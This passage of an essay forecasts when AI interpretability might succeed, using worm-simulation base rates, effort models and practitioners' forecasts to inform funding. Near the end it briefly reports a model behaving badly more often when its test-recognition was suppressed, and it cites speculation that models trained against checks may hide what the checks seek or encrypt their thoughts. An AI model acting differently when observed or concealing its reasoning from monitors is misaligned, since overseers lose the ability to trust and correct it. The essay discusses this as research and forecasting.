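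The formula is less absurd for the worm than for a human lifespan, because we know much less about how long it takes to simulate a nervous system. But the 20 per cent still depends on an assumption about how long such projects take, as well as on the forty years. Sevilla and Erdil's version assumes that all rates are equally plausible, which makes very slow progress seem unlikely from the outset.

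### Choosing a starting date

The result also depends heavily on when the forecaster starts counting:

| Start of the count | Years so far | Chance of success by 2036 | Year by which the chance reaches 50 per cent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1986, the wiring diagram | 40 | 20% | 2066 |
| 1997, the first simulation projects | 29 | 26% | 2055 |
| 2011, OpenWorm | 15 | 40% | 2041 |
| 2023, the atlas of measured signals | 3 | 77% | 2029 |

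Each of these dates is defensible. The forecaster wants to count only the years when people could have succeeded, since we learn little from failure in other years. That is a good argument against both 1986 and 2011, because nobody had measured the signals that a model needs by either date.

The argument seems to support starting the count in 2023, but the atlas has at most about 6 per cent of the scans that Haspel and colleagues think a full model needs. If they're right, researchers still can't succeed with the existing data, so the count hasn't started and $T$ is zero. The formula is then useless, because it gives a 100 per cent chance of success over any period.

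Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, dealt with the same problem in a long report on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. Laplace's rule gave a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2036, based on 64 years of failure between 1956 and 2020. The report traces this high figure mainly to the rule's built-in assumption of a 50 per cent chance of success in the first year. It replaces that with a lower number chosen by judgment. If the first-year chance is $1/X$, the report's usual version of the calculation comes to

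$$\frac{t}{X-1+T+t}$$

With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 20 per cent to 4 per cent. Here is the same correction applied to the worm:

| Start of the count | Simple formula | First-year chance of 1 in 20 | First-year chance of 1 in 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1986 | 20% | 14% | 7% |
| 2011 | 40% | 23% | 8% |
| 2023 | 77% | 31% | 9% |

The starting date hardly matters in the last column. Open Philanthropy found much the same for AGI, where moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raised one of its higher estimates only from 9 to 12 per cent. But the forecaster now has to choose $X$, which is roughly the number of years after which she would have expected, at the start, an even chance of success. That choice matters more than any other. Kaufman guessed in 2011 that the worm would take about 25 years in total, which corresponds to an $X$ of about 25.

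Open Philanthropy chose its values for the chance of success in the first year by looking at reference classes, such as ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. For AGI, it favoured a chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100.

Simulating the worm's nervous system belongs to at least two reference classes, which lead to opposite forecasts. One is attempts to simulate a whole nervous system, including OpenWorm, Nemaload and the Human Brain Project, none of which has succeeded. The other is attempts to describe something about the worm completely. Biologists have traced the ancestry of every cell in its body, mapped its wiring and sequenced its genome, and Haspel and colleagues count these among the field's most important contributions. Someone who uses this second class would expect the simulation to be finished once enough people work on it.

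### Counting effort instead of years

A year in which four people work on a problem should count for less than a year in which four hundred do. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a simple model for problems whose difficulty nobody knows even roughly. The problem has a fixed difficulty, and people solve it when their total effort reaches that amount. In the simplest case, if they have spent $E$ units of effort without success, the chance that $D$ more units will be enough is

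$$\frac{D}{E+D}$$

The effort formula has the same form as the formula for years, and it gives the same answer if effort is steady. But if everyone who has tried to simulate the worm has put in 100 person-years in total (a guess), a team of 50 would match that in two years. The effort formula gives the team an even chance of success in those two years, while the formula for years, counting from 1986, gives it 5 per cent.

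Effort also has to be measured in some unit, and choosing the unit causes the same trouble as choosing the starting date. The automated set-up that Haspel and colleagues propose would record about 139 hours a year (50,000 worms at ten seconds each). For one year of work with that machine, the chance of success is:

| Measure of effort | Spent so far | Added in the year | Chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
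| Years since the wiring diagram | 40 | 1 | 2% |
| Years since the atlas | 3 | 1 | 25% |
| Hours of recording | 75 at most | 139 | 65% |
| Worms recorded | 113 | 50,000 | 99.8% |

The bottom figure is absurd because it counts a worm recorded for ten seconds the same as one recorded for forty minutes. Hours are a better unit because the amount of data a model needs depends on recording time. But anyone who knows enough to choose hours can make a better estimate than the formula does. Haspel and colleagues' estimate of 250 hours is a more useful guide, even though it could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

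Cotton-Barratt also points out that work on one part of a problem may reveal little about the rest. A project may have ten sub-questions, with nearly all the difficulty in one of them, so solving the other nine helps only a little. The worm's wiring diagram took fifteen years, but the hard part turned out to be measuring what the neurons do.

### Automated research as a change of pace

Suppose a field has spent 10 units of effort on a problem. If it spends one more unit a year for five years, its chance of success in that time is 5/15, or 33 per cent. If automated researchers raise the pace to ten units a year, the chance over the same five years is 50/60, or 83 per cent. A forecaster who counts only years would give the same chance in both cases.

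That simple version may be too generous, because it gives a high chance of success to any effort that is large compared with what people have already spent. Cotton-Barratt prefers to assume that each doubling of total effort has the same chance of solving the problem, up to some maximum difficulty. The result then depends on that maximum:

| Assumption about difficulty | Five years at one unit a year | Five years at ten units a year |
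| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple formula, no maximum | 33% | 83% |
| Equal chance for each doubling, maximum 100 units | 18% | 78% |
| Equal chance for each doubling, maximum 10,000 units | 6% | 26% |

Research at ten times the pace makes a large difference under every assumption. In the last two rows, it more than quadruples the chance, however hard the problem might be. So a forecast for interpretability depends heavily on whether AI systems will soon do most of the research.

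AI systems already do some of this work. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the company found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and used another AI system to work out what they mean. A person who spent one minute on each feature, day and night, would need 57 years. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion features or more, and a billion would take the same person 1,900 years. Researchers had found circuits mostly by hand, and Anthropic was trying to automate that too, because it expected millions of them in one model.

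Automation should also help more with AI models than with worms. An automated researcher can run thousands of experiments on a language model at once, because the model is software. It would still have to breed worms and put them under a microscope, which would limit its speed.

There is good reason to doubt that the speed-up would be tenfold, because some of the work may still need people, such as deciding whether an explanation is correct. If a tenth of the work can't go any faster, speeding up the rest tenfold makes the whole only about 5.3 times faster, and the 83 per cent falls to 72. If half the work can't go any faster, it falls to 48.

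Effort also has to go in a useful direction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. The team got them to reconstruct a model's activity more accurately, but it was unclear what those gains meant. It now thinks it would have learned much faster by testing the autoencoders on concrete tasks. Automated researchers would have worked faster, but their effort would also have been wasted if they pursued the wrong measure.

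Good measures are also scarce. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's sparse language models, writes that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests his field can devise. Researchers therefore have to use weaker tests. An automated researcher could work on those too, but it might find wrong explanations that pass them.

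### From the worm to a frontier model

The 20 per cent for the worm is the chance that someone will build a working simulation of it. A frontier model's developer already has a working simulation of the model, so the number doesn't apply to AI. A closer equivalent would be the chance that someone will explain a fully measured worm, but nobody has had one to study.

A forecaster can instead use interpretability's own record. Amodei dates the start of mechanistic interpretability to about 2014, when researchers were studying image networks. Anthropic turned to language models in 2021. The simple formula gives a 45 per cent chance of a full explanation of a frontier model by 2036 if the count starts in 2014, and 67 per cent if it starts in 2021. Both figures are probably too high, for the same reason that the 91 per cent for the worm in 1987 was.

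Counting effort instead of years raises the chances of success further. Wiblin described the field in 2025 as having grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. If it grew steadily from 10 people to 300, they put in 775 person-years. Another five years at 300 people would add 1,500, and the formula would give a 66 per cent chance of success in that time, compared with 29 per cent when counting years from 2014.

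All these figures assume that a full explanation is possible. Anyone who accepts the argument that a large model has no short explanation should multiply them by a small number. The formulas can't show whether that argument is right, because the record of failure would be the same whether the goal was impossible or just very hard.

Researchers have a better chance of building a reliable check for one property, such as whether a model is deceiving its users, than of explaining the whole model. Anthropic's study of whether Claude can tell when someone is testing it, which DeepMind's team cites, was a partial success. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no bad behaviour on the usual tests, but it behaved badly about 8 per cent of the time when researchers partly suppressed its recognition of tests.

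Whether this counts as a success changes the forecast. With no successes since 2014, the chance of one in the next five years is 29 per cent. Sevilla and Erdil also give a version for goals that people have reached before:

$$1 - \left(1+\frac{t}{T}\right)^{-(S+1)}$$

With one success in twelve years, this gives a 50 per cent chance of another within five.

The modest goal is harder than it looks because the answers must be reliable. One commenter on Gao's essay argues that answering even a single question about a model with certainty requires showing that nothing hidden anywhere in the model would change the answer. That takes almost as much knowledge as a full explanation. A check that is right most of the time needs far less, so the estimate depends on how many mistakes people will accept.

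A check may also stop working. Another commenter points out that training a model to pass a check rewards it for hiding whatever the check looks for. A third adds that a capable model might encrypt its thoughts. The formulas assume that success is permanent, which is true for the worm's genome but may not be for a test for deception.

### What people in the field forecast

In his 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that he "would bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced models within five to ten years (between 2030 and 2035). He compares this to a brain scan. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Neither the bet nor the goal requires a full explanation of a model.

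His evidence is recent progress. A year before he wrote, nobody could trace a model's steps from "Dallas" to "Austin". In another experiment, one team deliberately planted a fault in a model and several other teams found it, some using interpretability tools. Like the contractor forecasting the new school, he is looking at the plan and the work so far. The plan may be good, but so was Dalrymple's, and Dalrymple was badly wrong about how long it would take.

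Amodei's forecast of five to ten years assumed the field's "current trajectory". In the same essay, he wrote that AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If they arrived that soon and worked on interpretability, his forecast would be cautious. He was more worried that they would arrive before anyone could inspect them.

Eric Ho, who runs the interpretability company Goodfire, predicts that people will "fully decode" neural networks by 2028, according to *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, a podcast from the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital. His forecast combines the hardest version of the goal with the earliest date, and his company sells tools for reaching it. Counting from 2014, the simple formula gives about a 14 per cent chance of success in the next two years, even assuming the goal is possible.

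Hendrycks and Hiscott give no date for reverse-engineering a neural network. In AI Frontiers they advise people to put fewer resources into mechanistic interpretability, without stopping all the research, and to "assume it will not work out" when planning. They argue from the field's record and from other complex systems, writing that meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracing every molecule and that few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. They don't mention the worm, although it might seem to support them.

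The people who have argued from the worm at length, such as Kaufman, were mostly interested in emulating human brains. Seol did argue from a failure of neuroscience to the failure of AI interpretability, but used the microprocessor as the example instead of the worm.

Researchers who work on full explanations are the least willing to name a year. DeepMind's team writes that near-complete reverse-engineering still feels "far out of reach", though it can't rule out that more time and investment would achieve it. Gao thinks it might not be possible, but that the benefit would be large enough to justify trying. His evidence is that the circuits in his team's sparse models are much simpler than GPT-2's name circuit. In the sparse models, about half a dozen small components can explain a behaviour of similar complexity, and a researcher can often understand them in a day.

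One commenter on Gao's essay comes closest to giving a timetable for this work. He would call a line of research promising if it could lead somewhere "given 10 years of effort, plus maybe lots of AI labour". This claim is much weaker than Amodei's and explicitly depends on automation.

### What long and short estimates mean for funding

If a useful check is five to ten years away, a funder should probably pay for as much work as the field can take on. Powerful AI might arrive first, so gaining even a year could matter. Amodei makes this argument about a one- or two-year American lead over China, which he thinks companies could use to get interpretability ready before they build the most powerful systems.

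A technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute (2015) adds a reason to favour early deadlines. If people need a solution soon, others have little time to work on it, so each extra unit of work matters more. In the simple effort model, one more unit adds about 5 percentage points to the chance of success when the field has done 20 units, but only about half a point when it has done 200. A funder who can't tell whether the deadline is 2030 or 2045 should therefore give the early date more weight than its probability alone would suggest.

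If a full explanation is forty years away, the case for funding research towards it is weaker. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, an essay that criticises DeepMind's change of direction, still calls this research a "slow burn bet" and a hard sell when timelines are short. A funder who expects powerful AI in the 2030s would do better to support methods that work without a full explanation, such as the representation engineering that Hendrycks recommends.

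But a long estimate partly reflects how little people have spent. With more money for shared tools such as calcium sensors and cell markers, researchers might have finished the worm atlas years earlier. The equivalent for interpretability would be better tests of whether an explanation is right, which automated researchers would also need.

Some scientists object to planning by deadline at all. A commenter on DeepMind's post asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans that would produce results within ten years. Fundamental discoveries often come from curiosity, but a funder trying to make a particular technology safe can't wait indefinitely for one.

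Gao proposes as a milestone a fully understandable model as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018. He thinks better tests could lead to such a model, and that studying it would teach researchers how to make an understandable GPT-2. If a well-funded team built the first in three years and the second in one, a funder could estimate the pace from those results instead of from formulas for goals nobody has reached. If the team were still working on the first after ten years, the funder would have a much better reason for pessimism than research on the worm provides.
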